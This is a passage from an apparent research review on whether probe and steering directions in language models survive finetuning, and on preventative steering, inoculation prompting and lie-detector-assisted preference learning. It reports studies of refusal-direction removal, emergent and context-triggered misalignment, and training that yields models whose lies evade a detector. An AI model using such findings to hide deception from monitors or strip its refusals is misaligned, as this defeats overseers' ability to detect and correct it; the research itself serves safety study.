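Recent work on summarisation is a better example of finetuning that carries over to new data. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) trained models to label each token as correct or corrupted in summaries with inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November". The training used LoRA and a classifier on an intermediate layer. The researchers then discarded the classifier, kept the LoRA weights and let the model write summaries as usual.

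Three models with four to eight billion parameters were trained on one dataset and tested on 11 others, with a separate model checking each summary sentence against the document. On average across the three models, the method beat direct preference optimisation, ordinary finetuning on correct summaries, and several other methods. It scored highest on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and close to the best on Llama 3.1 8B. Shorter or more cautious summaries did not fully account for the gains. Labelling whole summaries instead of tokens did not bring a similar benefit.

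Huang and colleagues interpret the result as steering that depends on the text. In the LoRA update BAx, the rows of A act as detectors of correct and corrupted tokens, and the columns of B act as steering vectors, each scaled by its detector's output. When they increased the contribution of B, the summaries became more accurate. Unlike in many of the probe experiments, learning to detect errors helped the model avoid them. One likely reason is that training changed the weights that produce the text, whereas a probe only reads activations.

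The property that transferred is agreement with a supplied document, which is narrower than truthfulness about the world. As a control, the labels were shuffled. This made the summaries from Llama and Gemma substantially worse, so for those models the method depended on real information about errors. Qwen trained on random labels still improved on the original model, so part of its gain on new datasets did not come from distinguishing correct tokens from corrupted ones.

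## Whether a direction survives further training of the model

Finetuning changes a model's weights, so a direction that worked before may no longer match anything the model uses. To test whether the old direction still works, researchers need to compare it with one fitted to the finetuned model, because finetuning can also make a model easier or harder to steer along any direction.

The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning, so two models trained from different random weights could represent truth along unrelated directions. Finetuning starts from the existing weights and often changes them only a little, so a direction fitted beforehand may survive. ITI's gains on Alpaca and Vicuna don't show whether this happens, because Li and colleagues refitted the directions in each model.

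### Truth directions from a base model

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a truth direction survives further training. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and two models trained from it, an SFT model (supervised finetuning on example responses) and Meta's fully post-trained Instruct model. In each model, they recorded the layer 12 residual stream at the last token of plain true and false statements, and computed the difference between the mean for true statements and the mean for false ones.

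For the intervention, the prompt showed four labelled statements, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". The researchers added the direction at layers 8 to 12 to change the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", or subtracted it for the reverse, always with a strength of 1. They used six datasets, on cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical elements and general science. They computed the direction for each dataset from the other five.

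Every result therefore also involves a transfer between datasets. The design separates the effect of new data from that of new weights by applying two directions to the Instruct model. Only the data are new for the model's own direction, while both the data and the weights are new for the base model's direction.

With D₋ and D₋* again measuring the model's average lean towards "TRUE" on false statements, before and after the shift, the effect of making false statements look true is

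(D₋* − D₋) / (1 − D₋)

An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels every false statement "TRUE" with complete certainty. This scale is stricter than Marks and Tegmark's, where an effect of 1 requires only as much confidence as the model has in true statements. The shift from −0.6 to 0.3 that scored 0.75 in the earlier example would score 0.9/1.6 = 0.56 here.

| Test dataset | Base model, own direction | SFT, own direction | SFT, base direction | Instruct, own direction | Instruct, base direction |
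|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Elements | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Science facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction worked about as well as the fresh one everywhere, with differences between −0.03 and +0.04. It did slightly better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which is odd, because a direction fitted in the model itself should be hard to beat. One possible reason is that the base model's difference of means was longer, so the same strength changed the activations more.

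The base model's probes also stayed accurate in the Instruct model, scoring between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above the fresh probes. On city statements, the base probe's accuracy rose from 81% in the base model to 96% in the Instruct model.

On Mistral 7B, the effects of the base direction and the Instruct model's own direction differed by at most 0.02. Du and colleagues left out Mistral's SFT version because probes on it did no better than guessing. Leaving it out was reasonable, since there was no working direction to compare with, but it excluded the model where the base direction seemed most likely to fail.

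A related experiment helps explain why the direction survived. The researchers copied activations between runs of the base model and runs of finetuned models. Copying from the base model into a finetuned one almost always changed the verdict as intended, but copying the other way often failed. The finetuned models can apparently still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

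Vectors learned by gradient descent seem to carry over less well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve maths reasoning and swapped them between versions of the same model. In one swap between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the transferred vectors produced only 28% of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors. Learned vectors may be more closely fitted to the weights of the later layers, though the change of task could also explain the difference.

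### Refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues did the same for refusal and got a different result. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then either added it while the model answered harmless requests or projected it out while the model answered harmful ones. The table gives the share of responses that open with a refusal phrase such as "I can't".

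| Model | Intervention | None | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Add, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Remove, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
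| Gemma 2 9B chat | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |

The base direction had limited transfer overall. It had very little effect in the Llama Instruct and Gemma models, but a large effect in two others. Adding it made the Llama SFT model refuse most harmless requests, and removing it from the small Qwen model cut refusals from 85% to 13%, which is most of the reduction achieved with the model's own direction.

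The obvious explanation is that developers train models to refuse, whereas models need no such training to judge whether Paris is in France. The base Llama model refused only 21% of the harmful requests. The method also made refusal harder to transfer, because the base and chat models were given the requests in different templates, and the researchers picked the best token position for each model separately (the fourth from the end for base Llama, the last for Instruct). In the truth test, every model in a family was given the same plain statements and tested at the same position. Some of the difference between the refusal directions may therefore come from the prompts.

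They also looked at confidence, since chat models are often more confident than base models. They compared entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that change how spread out the model's probabilities are with little effect on which token is most likely. Of the ten they picked in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after finetuning, so these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. The comparison involved no steering, so it is weak evidence on whether a confidence direction would still work after finetuning.

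### Rotation without much loss

A direction can rotate quite far during further training and still work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had finetuned on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, where many safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?").

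The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the transferred probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Simple geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a direction that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. Part of the rotation is probably in dimensions that hardly affect the probe's score, which is also why ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer between datasets poorly.

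These probes survived further training while the refusal directions mostly didn't, but the two results are compatible because Tsatsos tested only whether models recognise harmful requests, not whether they refuse them. Pretraining presumably teaches a base model to recognise dangerous requests, even if it seldom refuses them.

### Finetuning that changes what a model treats as true

Ordinary post-training isn't meant to change a model's view of the facts. Some finetuning does. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted truth probes in Llama 3.3 70B before and after three kinds of training:

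- Persona finetuning used 300 questions and answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin.
- Character training also rewarded answers that fitted the figure's worldview, and then had the model learn from descriptions of itself in that role.
- Emergent misalignment came from finetuning on bad medical advice, which made the model malicious on unrelated subjects as well.

How well a truth direction survives further training depends a good deal on the type of training, and also on the layer. At layer 56, the cosine similarity between the old and new probe weights was 0.82 after persona finetuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. At layer 30, it was 0.97 after persona finetuning.

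The old direction may still work even when the cosine is low. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far character training moved false claims the figure would have believed, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether, relative to false claims the figure would have rejected. On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, the shift was 0.20 with a refitted probe and 0.04 with the frozen probe. It was 0.39 when they kept the old direction but reset both ends of the scale using the trained model's activations.

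The old direction therefore captured the change, but the outdated scale obscured it. Steering could have the same problem, because a strength chosen for the original model may be too weak or too strong after finetuning. A failure caused by the old strength would then look like a failure of the direction.

A frozen probe is also hard to judge when finetuning may have changed what the model represents as true. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on invented documents to implant beliefs and habits. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated fictional entities as real. Before this training, truth probes separated statements about real entities from statements about fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 in both models tested. Afterwards, the same probes had an AUROC of 0.65 in Qwen3 14B and 0.82 in Llama 3.3 70B.

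The fall in Qwen could mean that its truth direction moved, or that the probe still worked and correctly registered the model's confusion. When asked directly, the finetuned Qwen model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. A milder method of implanting the beliefs, which trained the base model and then added the weight change to the chat model, left the probe at 0.75 and the probability given to the Tyrell Corporation at 18%. The two measures moved together, so at least some of the drop probably reflects a change in what the model represents as real. Refitting the probe on ordinary facts in the finetuned model would help distinguish the two explanations.

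### Why sycophancy can drift away while factual truth stays put

Ying and colleagues found that post-training changes how a model represents truth, which at first seems to contradict Du and colleagues. They trained probes on all five of their truth types except ethical and tested them on sycophantic lying, separately in base and chat models. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar to those of sycophancy probes in the chat models than in the base models.

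Both findings can hold, because the direction for factual statements can stay in place while the direction for sycophancy moves. Du and colleagues tested whether the factual direction stays in place when the weights change, whereas Ying and colleagues fitted new probes in each model and examined how the two directions relate to each other.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within every class. In the base model, true and false factual statements have means 4 apart on the first coordinate and equal means on the second. Honest and sycophantic answers have means 0.9 apart on the first and 2 apart on the second. A factual probe reads only the first coordinate, so its AUROC on sycophancy is Φ(0.9/√2), or about 0.74.

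Now suppose that post-training shrinks the sycophancy gap along the first coordinate to 0.43 and changes nothing else. The factual probe's AUROC falls to 0.62 on sycophancy but stays nearly perfect on factual statements, and a factual direction from the base model would work equally well in the chat model. A probe trained on sycophancy would also perform almost as well as before, because it can use the second coordinate.

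None of the six datasets in the carried-over test involves a user with an opinion, so that test could not have detected such a change. A more direct test would be to compute a sycophancy direction in the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This is plausible, but they did not test whether reversing the shift makes a model less sycophantic. The size of the effect also depends on how the probe is fitted. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily. Transfer was already weak in the base models, so post-training widened an existing gap.

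A truth direction from the base model may still work on plain facts after chat training, and so pass every test that uses them, while being even less related to the model's flattery than it was before. This is a practical risk for anyone who wants to steer a chat model.

### Directions from early in pretraining

Researchers can also carry a direction forward from a much earlier stage of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. At each of 17 checkpoints, they had the model continue texts about a character with the trait and texts about one with the opposite trait. They kept only the continuations that another model judged coherent and in character, then computed the trait's direction as the difference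 between the average activations for the two sets.

To steer, they replaced h with

h + cμ v/‖v‖

where v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ its length, μ the average length of an activation in the model being steered, and c the strength. Activations grow a lot during pretraining, so scaling by μ stops a vector from looking weak merely because it came from an earlier checkpoint.

Vectors extracted as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining could steer the finished chat model. Before that point, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work. The vectors came from stories about a character but were applied in chats with a user, so they had to work despite a change in text format as well as in the model's weights.

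The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. If only the component along the final direction mattered, and the effect was proportional to its size, the earliest vectors would have about 30% of the final vector's effect. Vectors from later checkpoints did generally have a larger effect on the chat model. These results fit a direction that gradually turns towards its final position better than they fit "the same direction persists", as Moskvoretskii and colleagues put it in one summary.

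Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked. Most of the drop for evil and sycophancy came during direct preference optimisation. Earlier training on example responses weakened impoliteness but not those two traits.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, with one clear exception. Vectors for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model, while early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly remained effective. Whether a vector survives further training can therefore depend on the trait, even within the same model, so the survival of a sycophancy vector would be weak evidence that a truth direction would also survive.

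There is less evidence from pretraining about truth directions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained a truth probe at successive checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, and found that its accuracy rose steadily between about 3,000 and 80,000 training steps. Each checkpoint had its own probe, so this shows when probes become able to detect truth, but not whether the early direction is the same as the finished model's. Applying the early probes to later checkpoints would answer that.

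### Spurious directions can survive too

There is no particular reason to expect finetuning to preserve truth directions more than others. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In the distilled models, most of them rotated about as far as the harmfulness direction did. This kind of stability seems to be a general result of finetuning from shared weights.

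The harmfulness probes also kept wrongly flagging harmless requests after transfer to the distilled models. In the base models, they flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so they partly respond to how a request sounds. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. Their AUROC hardly changed, which means they still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well overall, but AUROC alone would not have revealed the increase in false positives.

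A truth direction could have a similar hidden fault. A direction that tracks whether a city and a country belong together would carry over to the chat version if both models represent that match, but it would still push negated statements the wrong way. Du and colleagues used negated versions of the city and Spanish datasets to trace where the models store facts, but did not include them in the test of the truth direction.

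Adding those two datasets would take little work, as would testing the direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text in the chat model. That direction changed verdicts in LLaMA 2 but was not a good detector of truth. If it keeps its effect in the chat model as well as the truth direction does, then surviving post-training is no evidence that a direction represents truth.

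## Steering vectors and probes used while a model is being finetuned

Researchers can also use a direction during finetuning. In preventative steering, they add a trait's vector only while the model trains on data that exhibits the trait. They then test the trained model on new prompts without the vector. If it shows little of the trait, that suggests its weights picked up little of it.

### How preventative steering works

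In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined the method in detail, mostly with an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5 7B. Their vector v was the difference between the mean activations for answers that displayed the trait and for answers that displayed its opposite. They finetuned the model with LoRA on malicious answers to users' questions, adding αv to the output of layer 20 at every token. Afterwards they removed the vector and had another model score the finetuned model's answers to 20 open-ended questions for evil, from 0 to 100.

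The usual reasoning is that the vector already supplies some of the trait during finetuning, so the weights need to change less. Suppose a measures how much of the trait the weights produce, starting at 0. The vector adds α, and the loss is (a + α − 3)²/2, which is lowest when the total is 3. Ordinary finetuning (α = 0) moves a to 3. With α = 3, the loss is zero from the start, so a stays at 0. With α = 5, finetuning lowers a to −2, so once the vector is removed, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

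After finetuning, the evil score was 33.3 with the vector at α = 2 and 91.7 without it. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

The strengths that protected the model best were in the overshooting range. If the vector only supplied what the data called for, adding it should lower the loss. Before training, the loss was lowest at α = 0.75, and at α = 2 it was higher than with no vector at all (3.97 compared with 3.70). Yet stronger vectors kept giving better protection, with evil scores of 63.3 at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 9. The chain rule explains the connection:

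dL/dα = Σ ∇L(hₜ) · v

where the sum runs over tokens t and ∇L(hₜ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at token t. Beyond the strength with the lowest loss, this sum is positive, so gradient descent pushes activations away from the trait.

Overshooting can also remove a trait that the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued to train a strongly evil model on the same data, adding the vector left its score 61 points lower than training without it.

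Pressure along v can't be the whole explanation, though. In shorter runs without steering, the researchers deleted the part of the gradient that lies along v, and the model still learned the trait almost as well as before (89.6, compared with 90.0). Finetuning can evidently produce the trait without pushing the model along v.

The method can also keep a model from learning harmless patterns in the same data. In one test, the malicious answers were all in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning made 99.4% of the model's output uppercase, but steering at α = 2 cut this to 50.8%. Stronger vectors gave nearly complete protection against the trait but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

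### A hallucination vector that mostly changed refusals

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit from November 2026, found that using a hallucination vector in training did not affect hallucination most, although it should if the vector represents that one trait. The experimenters finetuned three chat models on data that taught them to make things up, while adding the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured hallucination and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that each model complied with.

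| Model | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the fall in compliance came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. MMLU accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%, so a test of general ability would not have detected the change.

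This suggests the vector is not specific to hallucination, because steering with it changed what the models learned about refusing far more than what they learned about hallucinating. This may be because the vector contrasts inventing an answer with admitting ignorance, and so partly encodes willingness to answer at all. Steering with it during training could then produce weights that make the model less likely to answer, including when a request is harmful.

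Without steering (strength 0), Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after finetuning on the hallucination data, but with only 8% after finetuning on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may mostly have prevented that. The experimenters didn't run HarmBench on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering preserved their existing refusals or added new ones. They also didn't test whether the models began to refuse harmless requests, which would be a serious problem that MMLU wouldn't detect.

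Each result comes from a single training run. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of 39 to 85 points in three models, but it could easily explain many of the smaller differences. For example, with the sycophancy vector, Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Repeated runs are needed to tell whether such small, opposite changes are more than chance.

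Grant and colleagues found another case where a vector affected more than its own trait. An evil vector at strength 5 cut a model's learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, close to the 56.2 they got with a sycophancy vector at strength 1.5. The sycophancy vector at strength 5 only lowered evil from 91.7 to 81.4. The evil vector may include something a model learns from both kinds of training data, such as a disregard for the user's interests.

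Of the six traits compared, hallucination, the one closest to untruthfulness, was the trait against which preventative steering was least effective. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3 4B, a vector at strength 3 barely changed the score (99.2 to 98.5).

### Teaching new facts without teaching invention

Preventative steering was better at preventing hallucination when the training data were true. The method's developers finetuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-answer pairs. A model can learn the individual facts from such data, but it can also learn a broader habit of stating things it has no prior knowledge of.

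Ordinary finetuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more on other questions. Steering with a hallucination vector at strength 1.25 during training returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Steering the finished model strongly enough to reach the same score left accuracy at 37%.

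This is a more useful test of generalisation than the audit's hallucination test, because the training data contained no invented answers and the evaluation questions covered different subjects. This experiment also applied the vector at every layer, while the audit applied it at only one. Either difference could explain why hallucination fell here but stayed high in the audit. The loss of 14 points on true facts fits the suspicion that the vector partly encodes readiness to answer.

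### Inoculation prompting

An instruction can play the same role as the vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which every training example includes an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, and the instruction is left out at test time. Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". On general chat prompts without that instruction, the model answered in English and often still used capitals. Both the use of capitals and the suppression of Spanish therefore carried over from maths to general chat.

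Grant and colleagues found that inoculation gave about the same protection as preventative steering at comparable settings. Inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered the evil score to 31.6, whereas random sentences left 97% of the trait in place. The inoculation prompts also lowered the loss on the training data from 3.70 to 3.36, which is consistent with the idea that they account for the trait and leave less for the model to learn in its weights.

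The methods differed more in a model that was already evil, where the three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points relative to further training without them, while the vector lowered it by 61. In a moderately evil model, a single fixed prompt did somewhat better than three, but still much worse than the vector. A prompt can make the trait unsurprising, but apparently doesn't push the model away from it as a strong vector does. However, inoculation prompts worked better than the vector for hallucination on Qwen3 4B, lowering the score to 56.3.

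### A trait that returns in the right context

A model may score low for a trait on new prompts only because it has tied the trait to its training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. The finetuned model behaved well on standard tests but gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under certain system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model did not do this under the same system prompts.

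TruthfulQA can miss this kind of problem too. In a related experiment without inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes. The finetuned model matched the original on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such cases. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, the prompts that brought a suppressed behaviour back tended to produce activations similar to those in the inoculated training context. Similarity in activations predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours, but it suggests choosing test prompts by the activations they produce as well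 as by topic.

These experiments concern prompts and mixed data, and a vector might create weaker ties to context. However, the scores depended on context for preventative steering too. When Grant and colleagues tested their models with a system prompt different from the one used in training, most of the evil that remained after either kind of defence disappeared. Testing with one system prompt therefore gives an incomplete picture of what the weights have learned.

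### Steering that puts a behaviour into the weights

Adding a vector during training can also have the opposite purpose, which is to teach a behaviour. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Ordinary GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

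VSPO (vector-steered policy optimisation) samples the answers in a group at different steering strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3. The score is

r = correctness + kα

where α is the strength and k sets how much the behaviour counts. With k = 1, a correct answer sampled at α = 0.3 scores 1.3, a correct unsteered answer scores 1, and a wrong answer at α = 0.3 scores 0.3. The update then makes the high-scoring answers more likely in the model without the vector.

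Because of this last step, VSPO has the opposite outcome to preventative steering. In preventative steering, the vector is present when gradient descent computes the update, so the weights learn whatever the vector doesn't supply. In VSPO, the vector influences the sampled answers but isn't applied to the model during the update, so the weights have to reproduce its effect.

The result most closely related to truthfulness comes from questions whose prompts include misleading context favouring a wrong answer. Qwen3 4B initially answered 23.6% of these correctly. Many groups of samples generated without steering contained no correct answer, so GRPO had little to learn from. Steering produced more answers that resisted the misleading context, and accuracy after VSPO training was 64.2%, the highest of the methods compared.

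The model learned much of this behaviour from the reward for correct answers. The vector had to make correct answers common enough for the model to learn from them, which it could do without representing independence of mind in general. A model that learned to reject suggestions would also do well on misleading context, so a useful further test would include correct suggestions.

Zhang and colleagues also report two kinds of transfer. A vector for expert-style explanations, fixed at the start, still had its intended effect on checkpoints saved throughout training, which fits the earlier evidence that directions often survive finetuning. They also used a verbosity vector built from maths questions to train a model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model reached 60.8% accuracy with answers averaging 2,345 tokens, compared with 59.1% and 2,617 tokens when the reward simply penalised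 length. The vector was therefore useful outside maths, but this was easier than a frozen transfer test because the model trained on the new dataset.

### Using a probe as part of the reward

A probe can change what a model learns without touching its activations. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat this as another version of preventative steering. Their starting point is a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the original model:

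π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π* is the probability after ideal training, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose human raters prefer overconfident answers, so overconfidence adds 0.69 to the reward. With β = 1, training doubles the odds of an overconfident answer relative to an equally good modest one, because e^0.69 is about 2.

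To cancel the reward's preference for overconfidence, the researcher subtracts a multiple of a probe's overconfidence score s, so the reward becomes r − λs. Steering towards overconfidence during training, or using an inoculation prompt, should have much the same effect by making the original model account for that preference.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B by adding one of five traits, including overconfidence, to 5% of the training prompts. They built each trait's direction from separate synthetic data. Steering, inoculation prompts and reward correction all substantially reduced the traits on two outside sets of prompts, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Removing individual tokens that expressed the trait worked less reliably, except for a habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on particular words.

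*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers, and its verdicts served as labels for a probe that flags likely hallucinations. When the probe flagged a claim, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were used as a reward for reinforcement learning. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

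The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from fixing the flagged claims themselves. Only the remaining 10 came from the trained model writing more accurately by itself, so 10% is the relevant figure for whether the weights became more truthful.

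The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. However, the test questions were the same long-form kind as the training questions. MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. The experiment therefore shows a modest gain in accuracy on one kind of writing, with little sign of wider benefit.

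### Lie detectors that help label the training data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to decide which answers to check carefully before training. They built a dataset, DolusChat, of 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt that lists some facts, a user's question about them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. For example, a company's finance chief asks an assistant whether anything went wrong with its recommendations, and the lie conceals an incident recorded in the system prompt.

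The researchers fitted a logistic probe to Llama 3.1 8B's middle layer, using correct labels for 5% of the examples. On the rest, they simulated two kinds of labeller. An expensive labeller reviews the answers that the probe flags and prefers the truth, while a cheap labeller handles everything else and tends to prefer the lies. Truthful answers get a reward of 1, flagged lies −1 and unflagged lies 2. The chance that the final label favours the truthful answer is

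P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

The labels favour the truth 88% of the time when the probe detects the lie and 27% of the time when it misses it. If the probe detects 90% of lies, about 82% of all labels favour the truth.

The model then trains on these labels, and the probe has no further role until evaluation. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers to new prompts from the same dataset were deceptive. It agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

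Three conditions favoured honest models:

- Accurate detectors: a model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of the lies in the training data.
- Strong regularisation: a larger penalty for moving away from a reference model reduced lying under GRPO. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a high enough penalty brought the rate close to zero.
- Off-policy training: direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept the rate below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, it was 15%.

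Under less favourable conditions, training can also produce models whose lies the detector misses. A good detector score is therefore not enough to show that a model has become honest, which is why the separate check by GPT-4o was essential. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of the labelling process for the same reason.

Finetuning could produce an honest model even if the probe used as a lie detector can't tell lies from truthful answers. A detector that flagged every answer would catch 100% of lies and send everything to the expensive labeller, whose reviews would probably make the model honest. To judge the probe, researchers also need its false positive rate, the share of truthful answers that it flags.

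### Larger models and detectors from other datasets

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models and reported these false positives. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% in a 405-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

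This is encouraging, but the measure counts only lies that the detector misses, so it can fall either because the model lies less or because the detector catches more of its lies. The researchers ran few experiments on the largest model. They also held the distance from the reference model roughly constant during training, so the trend may not apply to much more aggressive training.

They also tried detectors trained on different data, either MASK, the honesty benchmark mentioned earlier, or 612 simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's work. A probe trained on those statements then had to detect answers that contradicted a system prompt.

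Models finetuned with detectors trained on other datasets had rates of undetected deception close to those of models finetuned with DolusChat detectors, especially when the detectors were set to catch at least 90% of lies. But the detectors from other datasets flagged many more truthful answers. For Qwen models, MASK detectors that caught 90% of lies also flagged over 30% of truthful answers. DolusChat detectors flagged less than 3% at the same setting in models above one billion parameters.

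The expensive labeller hides much of this weakness, because an unnecessary review of a truthful answer costs money but doesn't corrupt the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version without that labeller, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. Even with a MASK detector that flagged up to about half of the truthful answers, this version did no worse than the standard one.

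Preference training can tolerate a detector that raises many false alarms. Suppose the detector flags nearly every lie and half of the truthful answers. When it flags only the lie, the truthful answer is labelled as preferred 88% of the time. When it flags both answers, either is equally likely to be preferred. On average, the truthful answer is preferred about 69% of the time. Successful preference training is therefore a lenient test of whether the detector recognises honesty on new data.

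Detectors trained on answers from other models also often gave false alarms on answers from the model being trained, even when the subject stayed the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, at the most sensitive settings, they flagged more than half of its truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend training the detector on the model's own answers whenever the model will also be trained on them.

The tests of the finished models stayed much closer to the training data than these tests of the detectors did. In both studies, the models were trained on DolusChat and tested on new prompts from it, where a lie means contradicting information in the system prompt. A model could learn never to do that and still repeat popular myths, invent obscure facts or agree with a mistaken user. Running the same models on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, without the detector, would show whether any of the honesty extends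 beyond DolusChat.
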